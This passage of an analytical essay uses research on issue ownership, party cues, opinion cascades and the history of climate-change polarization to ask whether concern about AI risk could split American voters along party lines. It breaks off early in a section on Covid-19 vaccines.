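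Competence still matters after an issue has become divisive, and failure can then do a party more harm. When the website for the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's health insurance law, broke down in 2013, it hurt the Democrats and helped the Republicans, who had opposed the law. Van der Brug thinks a governing party runs its greatest risk in this situation, because the opposition can say it offered an alternative. A party that passed a strict AI law over its rival's objections would take the same risk.

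### Whether ownership only restates party loyalty

Critics suspect that the theory is circular. If Democratic voters say their party is better on health care because they are Democrats, their answer can't explain why they vote for it. Van der Brug therefore recommends that researchers drop competence from their models of issue voting altogether. When a British voter says that UKIP, an anti-immigration party that has never governed the country, is "best able to handle immigration", Van der Brug suspects that the voter simply wants less immigration and wants the issue to get higher priority.

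Stubager and Slothuus (2012), in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*, used a survey of 4,018 Danes after the 2007 election to test whether party loyalty shapes voters' views of which party handles an issue best. They found that it was the strongest influence. Strong supporters of the right were 65 percentage points less likely than strong supporters of the left to say that a government led by the Social Democrats would be best for the environment.

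Even among people with the same party loyalty, respondents who thought the environment had improved greatly under the right-wing government were 50 points less likely to choose the Social Democrats than those who thought it had become much worse. In line with Petrocik's point about constituencies, Danes who thought a left-wing party best represented people on the lowest incomes were more likely to trust the left to distribute wealth fairly, whatever their own party.

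Green and Jennings also answer the critics by showing that a party's supporters and opponents largely agree about what it is best at, even though they disagree about how good it is. In late 2007, Republicans, Democrats and people with no party all ranked homeland security as President George W. Bush's best issue out of seven. They did not agree on every issue, and Iraq ranked fifth among Republicans but last among Democrats. Since even a party's opponents recognize its reputation, that reputation must reflect more than its supporters' loyalty.

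Party loyalty limits how many votes a party's reputation on an issue can move. For *Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters*, Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) surveyed 1,009 American adults in September 2019. Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party better on all six issues, though by less on the issues that the other party owned. The researchers then showed people headlines about either issues that Republicans own, such as terrorism, or issues that Democrats own, such as health care, and asked how they would vote.

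Headlines about Republican issues raised support for Republican candidates only among the 161 people who leaned toward neither party. In further analysis, the effect appeared only among independents who knew which party had the better reputation on which issue. The experiment is a fairly weak test, since participants saw a few headlines in one sitting and were asked about Donald Trump, on whom most people had already made up their minds. But if the result is right, the arithmetic above greatly overstates the gains. Independents were 16% of the sample, so if only they respond to a change of subject, the gain of 1 point shrinks to about 0.16, which is less than the loss from annoying the hypothetical faction. An issue can still decide a very close election, but a party would need a large lead on it to make emphasizing it worthwhile.

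### Why parties talk about the same issues anyway

A separate objection is that parties don't do what the theory predicts. *The conceptualisation and measurement of issue ownership* cites several studies in which parties favored their own issues, and a longer list of mostly later studies in which they often took up a rival's issues. Egan also judges the evidence on campaigns to be mixed. Candidates often end up discussing whatever voters are worried about.

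Arithmetic can explain much of this, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose a party trails by 20 points on an issue that 30% of voters weigh, which lowers its overall margin by 6 points. If it campaigns on the issue, it halves its deficit to 10 points but raises the share of voters who weigh the issue to 35%. The issue now lowers its margin by 3.5 points, so the party gains 2.5 points by campaigning. Now suppose only 5% of voters weigh the issue at first, and the campaign raises this to 10% while again halving the deficit. The issue lowers the party's margin by 1 point both before and after the campaign, so offending even one donor would make silence the better choice. We should therefore expect parties to campaign on a rival's issues when many voters already care about them, and to avoid those issues when few do. By the same reasoning, a party that avoids AI when few people vote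 on it may have to start talking about it if more people do, even if its rival has the better reputation on the issue.

When a party takes up an issue its rival owns, the rival usually keeps ownership. In the mid-1990s President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, pursued tax relief for parents and low-paid workers, but voters still trusted Republicans more on taxes. In 2003 a Republican Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, but Democrats kept their lead on health care. Budge came to think that "ownership" was misleading, because a party can't get rid of its issues either and has to make the best of them.

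A party may have reason to talk about an issue even when most voters dislike its position. Basu and Knowles (2018) suggest that it does so to reach the minority who agree, since people may hesitate to vote for a party if they don't know where it stands on something important. A party that opposed all regulation of AI could fail to persuade most voters and still win over those who shared its view but had been unsure of its position.

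## How listeners infer a party from a stated concern

When one party talks about an issue more than the other does, people can guess a stranger's party from the stranger's concern about that issue. How often they guess right depends on whether the stranger resembles the politicians they have heard discuss it.

### What a concern reveals about a speaker

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, implies that how much a listener should learn about a speaker's party from a stated concern depends on how common the concern is among Democrats compared with Republicans. The listener learns nothing about the speaker's party from a worry that 90% of each party shares, but learns quite a lot from one that 3% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans share, even though hardly anyone in either party holds it.

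Pew found in June 2025 that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were worried about AI. At those rates, a town with 1,000 supporters of each party would have 510 worried Democrats and 500 worried Republicans. Someone who met one of these worried people and guessed "Democrat" would be right 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A politician's concern about AI risk could be a clue to their party. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of Democratic politicians and 10% of Republican politicians made AI risk a main theme of their campaigns. Among 100 politicians from each party, 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans would campaign on it, so a politician who did so would have a 30 in 40, or 75%, chance of being a Democrat.

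In general, if $C$ stands for voicing the concern, $D$ for being a Democrat and $R$ for being a Republican, then

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C \mid D)\,P(D) + P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

When the parties are the same size, $P(D)$ and $P(R)$ cancel, and only the ratio of $P(C \mid D)$ to $P(C \mid R)$ matters. That ratio is 3 to 1 for the invented politicians and 1.02 to 1 for Pew's voters.

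Party size matters a good deal when one party is larger than the other. In a state legislature with 20 Democrats and 80 Republicans, the same invented rates would give 6 Democrats and 8 Republicans who campaign on AI risk. A legislator who campaigned on it would probably be a Republican, even though Democrats would be three times as likely to do so.

Worry is a fairly weak clue to party, even with the wider gap in YouGov's September 2026 poll, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. If the parties were the same size, a listener who assumed that everyone who gave that answer was a Democrat would be wrong about 35% of the time.

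A listener who hears more than one opinion can combine them by multiplying the ratios, as long as the opinions are unrelated within each party. Suppose that a politician who campaigns on AI risk also promises a large tax cut, and that Republicans are six times as likely as Democrats to promise one. The odds of 3 to 1 that the politician is a Democrat become 1 to 2, and the probability falls from 75% to 33%.

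### Mistaking voters for politicians

The listener learned the 75% figure from politicians and is wrong to apply it to a neighbor. Among the 1,010 worried people in the town, this listener would expect about 250 Republicans, but there would be 500.

*The Group Theory of Parties* gives a general reason to expect this kind of error: most Democratic politicians take liberal positions on issue after issue and most Republican politicians take conservative ones, but conflict between the parties' ordinary supporters is not especially ideological. Unlike private citizens, politicians also have donors and primary voters who give them reasons to take up or drop a subject.

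Applying the figure to scientists is a slightly different mistake. Suppose 80% of the scientists in some field are Democrats, and the Democrats and Republicans among them worry about AI at the same rate. A worried scientist would then have an 80% chance of being a Democrat, but so would a scientist who thought the worry was silly. A listener who guesses "Democrat" will usually be right, and may conclude that the warning comes from the scientist's politics, but the guess is usually right only because most scientists in the field are Democrats.

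*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar misjudgment of the other party's voters in a survey of environmental attitudes. In the survey, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, then estimated how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large error. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

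People also misjudge who belongs to each party. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a March 2015 survey that asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 6% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39% | 11% |
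| Democrats who are Black | 42% | 24% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38% | 2% |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 39% | 21% |
| Republicans who are evangelical Christians | 42% | 34% |

Ahler and Sood explain the errors with an idea close to Bayes' rule. A trait becomes part of a group's stereotype when it is much more common inside the group than outside it, even if few members have it. Very few Republicans earn over $250,000, but if the share among Democrats is smaller still, people can come to picture the typical Republican as rich and forget how rare such incomes are. Similarly, a few prominent Democrats who warn about AI could lead people to picture the typical Democrat as worried about it.

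These guesses concern the share of a party that has some trait, while a listener needs the chance that someone with the trait belongs to the party. The first kind of error can easily cause the second. If a listener believed that 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans worried about AI, Bayes' rule would give 75% for a worried neighbor, the same as for the invented politicians. The listener's reasoning would be perfectly good, and only the starting figures would be wrong. (Overestimating both parties' worry by the same factor would do no harm, because the ratio would stay the same. But further experiments by Ahler and Sood suggest that people's errors are specific to the parties and don't come from a general difficulty with percentages.)

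Supporters of both parties overestimated these shares even for their own party, though they made larger errors about the other one. For seven of the eight groups in the survey, the people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors. That is only a correlation, but it fits Ahler and Sood's suggestion that people learn mainly from the media who belongs to each party. If they are right, people who follow the news closely may be especially likely to misjudge the party of a neighbor who worries about AI.

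A mistaken guess about party can also become more accurate if it discourages Republicans from voicing their worry. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans worry at Pew's rates, but that 20% of worried Democrats mention it online and only 10% of worried Republicans do, because the Republicans' friends would take them for Democrats. About 10% of all Democrats and 5% of all Republicans would then post about it, and 67% of the people posting would be Democrats. Listeners would find their guess confirmed fairly often, even though the two parties worry at nearly the same rate.

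### How people guess a stranger's party

Researchers can test directly how people make these guesses with a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge profiles of imaginary people assembled from randomly chosen details. One profile might combine military service with a concern for the environment, and the next might combine it with a concern about crime. Because the details vary independently, researchers can tell how much each detail changes the judgment.

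Goggin, Henderson and Theodoridis used this method with imaginary candidates, giving each one randomly chosen issue priorities and biographical details. Participants guessed each candidate's party or ideology. UC Merced's *Theodoridis Published in Political Behavior* (2019) reports that voters with high and low political knowledge tended to agree about which issue positions went with which party, but found biographical details harder to interpret. So even people who pay little attention to politics seem able to guess a candidate's party from the candidate's issues.

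In *Groups, Behaviors, and Issues as Cues of Partisan Attachments in the Public*, Barber and Pope (2022) showed participants randomly generated biographies of candidates and voters and asked them to guess each person's party. In both cases, participants relied mainly on the person's positions on issues. Most issues affected the guess more than group memberships or habits did, with sexual orientation a partial exception.

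Barber and Pope then looked at the participants' own biographies and found that issue positions mattered far less to their own party ties, which group identity predicted better. People therefore treat a stranger's opinions as a much better guide to party than their own opinions would be. This is the closest evidence that a Republican worried about AI risk would be misread, though it comes from issues the parties had argued over for years.

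Listeners may rely on weaker clues when they have nothing better. For *Cued by Culture* (2021), Hiaeshutter-Rice, Neuner and Soroka asked 501 people to name objects and activities they associated with each party. Respondents easily named guns, trucks and hunting for Republicans, and hybrid cars, organic food and yoga for Democrats. When rating a list of 26 items, they even associated microbrewed beer with Democrats and suits with Republicans.

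The researchers also showed people photographs of fictitious politicians giving speeches in front of different backgrounds. The backgrounds could change which party people thought the politician belonged to, but very rarely did when people also had clear information about the politician's policies. Similarly, a remark about AI may affect a guess about a stranger's party, but matter much less once the stranger has talked about abortion or taxes.

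Voters tend to link some issues to one party and others to neither, so listeners can't always infer a speaker's party from a stated concern. Before the 2022 midterms, the progressive group Data for Progress asked voters which party they associated with various policies. Jacobs and Blank report in *As the Midterms Approach, Voters Generally Affiliate Specific Issues With One Party* that 64% linked incentives for electric vehicles to Democrats and 8% to Republicans, while 74% linked an abortion ban to Republicans and 12% to Democrats. On raising highway speed limits, 57% named neither party.

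Respondents also split almost evenly over spending on veterans' benefits, but here the split arose because most partisans chose their own party. Among Democrats, 57% associated the spending with the Democratic Party, and 57% of Republicans associated it with the Republican Party. When a policy is popular with everyone, each party's supporters may assume that their own side favors it. People could respond to "keeping AI safe" as they did to veterans' benefits, and to a particular AI law more as they did to electric vehicles. AI would become a signal that everyone reads the same way only if Republicans and Democrats associated it with the same party.

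### How the same issue can go to either party

Listeners often assume that a party's supporters hold their views for some deep reason. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether views could instead line up with party by chance. They ran two online experiments with a total of 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans.

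The researchers borrowed the design from a study of music downloads, in which some unknown songs became hits in one group of listeners and flopped in another. In each experiment, they randomly divided participants among ten "worlds" whose members did not know about the other worlds. Everyone responded to statements on the same 20 subjects, chosen because few people had opinions about them. The subjects included robot lawyers, a ban on cryptocurrencies, and licenses for jurors.

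In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far. The statement appeared in blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple for a tie. Each participant's answer counted toward the color the next person saw. In the other two worlds, every statement appeared in purple, so participants answered without knowing what anyone else thought.

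When nobody has a prior opinion on an issue, the color showing which party is more likely to agree soon depends on luck. If five Democrats and five Republicans each answer by flipping a coin, there is about a three in four chance that more members of one party will agree than of the other. Suppose it is the Democrats. The next Democrat sees blue and becomes slightly more likely to agree, the next Republican becomes slightly less likely to, and the gap grows. After that, the color can change only if enough people in a row go against their own party, and the number needed grows as more people answer.

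In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, 62% of answers in the worlds with party information matched the side that the participant's party had taken so far, compared with 51% in the two worlds without it. With party information, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with a party and 21 points among the rest. Without it, the gaps were about 10 and 8 points, and the parties did not differ significantly on any issue.

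On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more supportive party in at least one world and Republicans were in at least one other. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, but in four other worlds the reverse was true. Between any two worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given issue was 49%.

The first ten people to answer predicted the outcome well. Across the eight worlds, the gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The issue's own appeal to each party, which Macy and colleagues measured in the worlds without party information, had a correlation of only 0.18. (One passage in the paper gives this figure as 0.43, which would make the issue's own appeal matter more, though still less than the first ten people.)

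Chance also determined which opinions went together. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, but in another world they were more likely to think so. A listener who had learned from either of the first two worlds that supporters of the ban were pessimists would have misjudged them in the other one. Similarly, a listener who had learned which party supported an issue in one world would often have guessed the wrong party in another.

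The second experiment, with 2,310 participants, gave a different result. The researchers turned the survey into a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party was more likely to agree with each statement. Before predicting, participants had to choose ideology, history or popularity as the explanation for their party's position. They gave their own opinion last.

Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people follow the crowd more closely, but 38% of predictions went against the party information on the screen. The issue's own appeal now correlated more strongly with the outcome (0.69) than the first ten people's responses did (0.42). They think that choosing an explanation made people consider why a party might like the idea and pay less attention to who had already agreed. The parties still divided in ways that varied between worlds, but the divisions were more predictable.

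### Whether AI risk could have gone the other way

Macy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a party split must have a deep cause. A plausible explanation for the split over AI risk is weak evidence of such a cause, because the opposite split would have been just as easy to explain. If Democrats talk more about AI risk, people can say that Democrats trust scientists and like regulation. If Republicans had taken up the subject first, people could have said that conservatives distrust California technology companies and don't want to gamble with what they have. Progressives might then have dismissed talk of extinction as advertising for the companies' products.

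The experiments can't show how strongly chance affects real politics, though. The colored text and the question, which began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", reminded people of their party every time they answered. In ordinary life, someone may first hear about AI from a colleague and not think of a party. But other features probably made social influence weaker than it is in real politics, because participants could not talk to one another and saw no news reports or advertisements about the issues.

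The experiments included no real leaders, which is a larger problem for applying the result to AI. Each early participant was an anonymous stranger who gave one answer, while a president can reach nearly everyone at once and can do so again later. Macy and colleagues mention that many Republican voters reversed their views after Richard Nixon, a Republican president, imposed wage and price controls in 1971. Leaders could therefore make an alignment depend on even fewer people than in the experiments, and could reverse it long after it seemed settled.

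AI risk was also more familiar from the start than licenses for jurors. Most people had seen films about rogue machines, and the usual remedies involve the old dispute about regulating business. The second experiment suggests that an issue's own appeal matters more when people think about why a party would support it. A proposal to license AI companies gives people an obvious reason to expect Democratic support.

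The danger and the proposed remedy are therefore worth considering separately. Neither party's traditional beliefs settle whether an AI could escape human control, so early speakers could plausibly have linked the concern to either party. But many speakers mention the danger together with compulsory rules for companies, and a listener who knows where the parties stand on regulation may come to associate concern about the danger with Democrats too.

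Even the remedy an ordinary person favors is a weak clue to their party. In the Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so if the parties were the same size, someone who wanted it would have a 55% chance of being a Democrat. The old dispute about regulation may have made a Democratic alignment more likely among politicians, but it had not yet sharply divided voters.

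Political scientists use the term *path dependence* for outcomes that depend on the order of events. Measuring it for AI risk would require rerunning American politics several times and counting how often Republicans took up the cause. Comparing states, countries and other technologies is a rough substitute. Unlike the separate worlds in Macy and colleagues' study, these cases can influence one another, because politicians in one place can read about what happened in another. They also differ in much more than who spoke first.

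## Climate change: a scientific warning that became a party position

Around 1990, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming. By 2010, their levels of worry differed more on global warming than on any other problem in a long list of national problems from the polling company Gallup, including illegal immigration and health care. Trump has since grouped warnings about AI with climate change as hoaxes, though people worried about AI were comparing the two issues long before he did.

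### From a campaign promise to Kyoto

Most Americans first heard of the greenhouse effect in the hot summer of 1988. That August George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight it with "the White House effect". This was a fairly ordinary promise for a Republican. The Senate had passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 without a dissenting vote, and in 1990, with Bush as president, 89 senators and 401 members of the House voted to expand the law. Guber (2017) notes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma cosponsored the 1990 bill in the House. In 2015 Inhofe threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea that the planet was warming.

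Ordinary voters were also less divided over the environment in 1990 than they later became. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, used Gallup polls on how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. After controlling for age, income and other traits, Guber found that the predicted difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat was about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

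Politicians began to divide over climate change when they discussed what to do about it. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed the first climate treaty, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it easily. The next year President Clinton proposed a broad tax on energy. No House Republican voted for the budget that contained it, and the Senate dropped the tax. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) reports that Republican leaders were soon attacking climate science as well as climate policy.

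The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their emissions. Five months before negotiators finished it, senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Vice President Al Gore was the protocol's best-known supporter, and the Clinton administration signed it anyway but never sent it to the Senate. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the debate about Kyoto. Guber reports that overall opinion hardly changed, but that Democrats and Republicans had started to move apart as they followed the leaders they trusted.

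### How Republican leaders changed sides

For another decade, some prominent Republicans wanted the government to act. In 2003 Senator John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman proposed emissions trading, in which the government caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap, and lets companies buy and sell them. Bush's 1990 law had used the same method against acid rain. The Senate rejected the bill by 55 to 43, but McCain still supported the idea as the Republican candidate for president in 2008. That April Newt Gingrich, who had led House Republicans to victory in 1994, appeared beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in a television advertisement funded by a group that Gore had founded. They agreed that the country should address climate change.

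The advertisement gave a misleading picture of Congress. In 2007 the magazine *National Journal* asked 72 members whether human-caused warming was proven beyond a reasonable doubt, and McCright and Dunlap report that 95% of the Democrats and 13% of the Republicans said yes.

After Barack Obama's election, Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so a climate law became a real possibility. In June 2009 the House passed an emissions trading bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. Opposition grew quickly. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes how Americans for Prosperity and similar groups turned the anger of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, against the bill. The industrialists Charles and David Koch, whose company had large oil interests, helped fund these groups. The Senate never voted on the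 bill.

Republicans who had supported action now risked losing their primaries. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in June 2010 by more than two to one. McCain, who faced a primary challenger that year, had stopped promoting emissions trading. By the autumn, doubt about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates. Mitt Romney accepted the basic science while running for president, and critics told him it was "political suicide". Gingrich disowned the advertisement during the same campaign.

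### The partisan gap since 1997

Since 1997 Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage who said the effects had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
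| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The figures for 1997 and 2016 come from Dunlap and colleagues, those for 2001 to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). Each party's figure is based on a few hundred people, so a change of 4 or 5 points from one year to the next may be due to chance.

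Until 2008, the partisan gap on climate change grew mainly because more Democrats came to think warming had begun, though people usually attribute the gap to Republicans becoming skeptics. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought so rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. Over the next two years, the Republican share fell by 13 points and the Democratic share by 6.

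Other questions show a similar divide. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. By 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked that question.

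The gap could also have grown because worried Republicans left the party. But McCright and Dunlap found that between 2003 and 2010 the people who called themselves Republicans became only slightly older, richer and more conservative, and concluded that Republicans had mostly changed their minds. I think that's right, because a drop of 10 points in one year would otherwise require a great many people to leave at once.

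### Why Republican voters turned

One explanation is that industry organized the doubt. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks promoted a small number of scientists who disputed the mainstream view. Reporters were used to quoting both sides, so they gave these scientists much more attention than their standing in the field justified. Bolsen and Druckman found in *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus* that the politicization of science limits how much people respond when they hear that scientists agree, which gives this explanation some support.

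The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that industry persuaded voters directly. Its campaign against climate science was under way by the early 1990s, but in 2001 about half of Republicans still thought warming had begun. According to McCright and Dunlap, many fossil fuel companies (though not ExxonMobil) stopped attacking the science after Kyoto. Yet the gap between the parties tripled between 2001 and 2008. Guber found that Republicans also came to worry less than Democrats about air pollution and rainforests, which doubts about climate science don't readily explain.

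Another explanation, which fits McCright and Dunlap's own results well, is that voters followed party cues. They combined ten Gallup polls and compared people who said they understood global warming "very well" with everyone else.

| Share who thought warming had begun, 2001–2010 | Understood it "very well" | Understood it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 79% | 62% |
| Republicans | 37% | 44% |

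If people were simply learning the science, those who felt well informed should have been more convinced in both parties. Instead, the gap was 42 points among people who felt well informed and 18 points among the rest. The likeliest reason is that people who follow the subject closely also know what their party's leaders say about it. (Feeling well informed isn't the same as being well informed, but college graduates were also further apart by party than other people were.)

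To test whether conservatives doubt climate change because they distrust scientists in general, Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared their views on climate change with their views on evolution, which many conservatives also reject. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. General distrust of science would not produce this difference. By comparing different periods and countries and running an experiment, Tesler also found that opinion about warming depended strongly on how many ideological cues people received. But a conservative who watches a lot of news hears think tanks, Republican politicians and Democratic politicians, so the comparison with evolution can't show which of them mattered most.

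Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, suspected that Republicans were reacting against Democratic messengers. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate skepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and each year from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure how often different messages, including cues from each party's leaders, appeared in news coverage, and tested which messages were associated with changes in skepticism. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with these changes, including among Republican voters.

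This evidence is limited because the series contain only 56 quarters and 29 years, and a lot happened at once in 2009. Democratic leaders talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a climate law, so Republicans could have been reacting to the law rather than to the people proposing it. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment can show that a cue changes people's answers, which the polls alone cannot. But its participants don't represent the whole country, and it can't reproduce the effect of hearing Al Gore talk about climate change for twenty years.

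Gore is often blamed for making climate change partisan, and Guber suggests that he emboldened opponents and helped to politicize the issue. The Gallup figures make me doubt that his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* did much of this by itself. In March 2007, 46% of Republicans thought warming had begun, compared with 45% a year earlier. The big drop in that share came between March 2008 and March 2009, when Obama won the presidency and the economy collapsed. If Republicans were reacting against Democrats, they seem to have reacted more to the prospect of a Democratic government than to Gore's film.

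In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could make it more effective, which might be partly because such a message is now so unusual.

Social pressure from friends and neighbors may also matter. In a statistical model of American opinion on climate change, the econometrician Jan Magnus found that it mattered much more than the media. The model also predicts that concern in Democratic counties would rise slightly if Republicans controlled all the news, which looks like the same kind of backlash in the other direction.

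These explanations are compatible, and the dates suggest a sequence. Industry and think tanks supplied arguments in the 1990s, and Republican politicians had mostly adopted them by 2007. Most Republican voters became doubtful only when a Democratic government tried to act, and by then they were hearing cues from both parties. I think politicians mattered most, because voters moved after they did. But without the industry campaign, the politicians might have had fewer arguments and less reason to make them.

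### The remedy made it a position issue

The parties could have treated global warming as a valence issue, much as they had treated dirty air. It became a position issue when the proposed remedies turned out to be taxes, regulations and treaties, which the parties had argued about for decades.

McCright and Dunlap explain that conservatives found the remedies so hard to accept because a binding treaty threatened economic growth, free markets, national sovereignty and the effort to reduce regulation. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, quote the Republican senator Rand Paul's view of cooperating with other countries on warming: "It's anti-American and anti-freedom." His complaint was about the policy, and a person could make it while accepting everything climate scientists say.

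Many Republicans came to doubt the warming itself. One possible explanation, which the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014, is that people doubt a problem when they dislike its solution. They showed participants a scientific forecast of rising temperatures along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market.

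Emissions trading doesn't fit this account easily. A Republican president had signed this market method into law, yet Republicans fought it as a tax in 2009. Part of the reason is that limiting acid rain affected mainly power plants, while limiting carbon dioxide would raise the price of nearly all energy. Most Republican senators had also voted against McCain's version in 2003, so they weren't objecting only because Obama was now in favor. But his support probably made it harder for any of them to break with their party.

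The remedy also helps to explain why Democrats ended up on the worried side. A 2015 Pew poll, which Guber cites, found people on the left more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain as well. If chance alone had assigned the sides, we would expect the right to be more worried in some of these countries. Path dependence surely still affected how fast American opinion divided.

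### Climate change as a warning for people worried about AI

In early 2020, people who worried about AI risk were already asking whether the issue could become partisan, as climate change had. Andrew Yang, who had campaigned on the dangers of automation, had just dropped out of the Democratic presidential race. One participant in an online forum discussion suggested that if Yang had won the nomination, Trump might have taken the opposite side on AI and taught his supporters to doubt the risk. The participant's rough model was that when one party takes up an issue, the other opposes it and voters follow.

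Another participant thought of parties as coalitions. People who want a policy join a party because its other members will support them in return, and their opponents then have a reason to join the other party. On this view, people worried about AI could cause the partisan split themselves by looking for allies in the party that seems the most obvious fit.

Merkley and Stecula's study, published that July, gives the worry about Yang some support. The coalition model explains why oil companies and Republicans ended up together, which simple opposition between parties does not. Both models leave out the remedy, though, and how much Republicans found to oppose would have depended on what Yang proposed.

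AI most resembles climate change in its proposed remedies. These are also usually regulations and treaties, which the parties already dispute. Few people can check either warning for themselves, so most have to decide whom to trust. The partisan gap in concern about AI was 1 point in Pew's 2025 polling, close to the 4 points Gallup found for climate change in 1997. The climate gap then grew to 41 points in thirteen years, so the similar levels of worry about AI across parties may not last.

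The analogy is weaker for industry. Oil companies paid people to deny the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies have warned about theirs. In the 2020 exchange, one participant thought this might make a split less likely. The other suspected that the companies had won over the more optimistic critics and intimidated the rest, and that an open conflict might come later. Geography may matter too. Oil and coal come largely from states that vote Republican, but many leading AI companies are in California, so Republicans have fewer local jobs to protect by defending them.

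AI risk also had no equivalent of Gore, a former vice president and presidential nominee who made climate change his cause. This lowers the risk of a partisan split but doesn't remove it, because Republican voters can take a cue directly from their own leader, without a prominent Democrat to react against.

The evidence for climate change also differs from the evidence for AI risk. Climate scientists can point to a temperature record, and by 2007 the UN's climate panel had called the evidence of warming "unequivocal". Nobody can similarly measure the chance that people will lose control of AI, so a Republican who doubts the danger may be following the party, but may also have listened to experts who doubt it.

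## Covid-19 vaccines and genetically modified food: one safety dispute divided the parties, one did not

In 2016, Democrats and Republicans gave pollsters similar answers about childhood vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, made from crops whose DNA scientists have altered. Ten years later, they disagree sharply about vaccines but still share many worries about how companies grow and process food. A safety dispute can therefore divide the parties, as climate change did, or leave the gap between them about the same.

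### Vaccines before and during the pandemic

Pew has asked four times whether healthy children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports a partisan gap of 4 points in 2016 and 7 points in 2019, with at least 79% of each party supporting the requirement both times.

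Trump had already posted doubts about vaccines on Twitter by then. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 people after the 2016 election. Some read his anti-vaccine tweets, and a comparison group read his tweets about golf. Trump supporters who read the anti-vaccine tweets became more hesitant about vaccines. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach, so the result may not hold for Trump voters in general, but it suggests that a leader could influence views on vaccines even when the parties mostly agreed.

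In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid for the development of Covid-19 vaccines and for millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized two of them that December. New vaccines typically take years, so Republicans had an unusually clear achievement to campaign on.

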